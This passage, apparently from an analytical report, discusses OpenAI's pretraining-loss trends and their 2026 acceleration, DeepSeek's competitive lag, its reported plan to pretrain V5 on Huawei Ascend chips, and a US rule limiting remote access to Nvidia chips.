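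Using the same data, the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It infers that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If so, OpenAI was scaling the same stage that had brought R1 close to o1, and DeepSeek had to increase its own RL just to avoid falling further behind. That would also explain why DeepSeek's lag didn't grow faster, since OpenAI's advantage in pretraining had stopped widening for a while. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text, and its tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so small differences between those models are unreliable.

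#### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

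This could be a one-time recovery. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has caught up with where it would otherwise have been. Two indices of what the finished models can do also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens.

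Even a one-time recovery would be bad for DeepSeek. V4-Pro used three times V3's pretraining compute, but OpenAI's base models started improving again at about the same time. CAISI tested V4 only two months after the break in the data, so its eight-month figure includes little of whatever OpenAI has gained since.

### Huawei chips and remote access

DeepSeek's own diagnosis is that it needs more pretraining compute, and two developments in November 2026 affect where it could get this.

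The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported on 3 November that DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练* (2026), the newspaper cited several people in the supply chain, and DeepSeek had previously used Ascend chips mainly for running finished models. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main chip. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan in any of these reports.

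The largest known step towards it came in June 2026, when a Huawei-led team reported post-training a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) traces the claim to the Shenzhen government and notes that the training adjusted all the model's parameters. Post-training can take much less compute than pretraining, so this is only modest evidence that V5's pretraining would work. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) writes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but still struggle with training them.

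The 16,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei has reportedly allocated to DeepSeek are equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. At V3's speed per chip, that many H100s would finish V4-Pro's pretraining in about 41 days. A run ten times as large would take over 13 months. The allocation is enough to pretrain another model of V4's size if Huawei's chips reach the same utilisation in a large cluster, but it is too small for a run ten times as large.

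Huawei's Ascend chips can also help with training indirectly, because serving users on them frees Nvidia chips for it. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that on 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips.

The new US rule on remote access has the opposite effect. It is closing off Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which Leong's interview described. Those chips would have suited V4's post-training well, because more than ten specialists can train independently in different places, while pretraining needs one tightly connected cluster. It isn't known how much DeepSeek relied on them. Without them, it would have to pretrain V5, run RL for its specialists and serve users on the chips it has in China.
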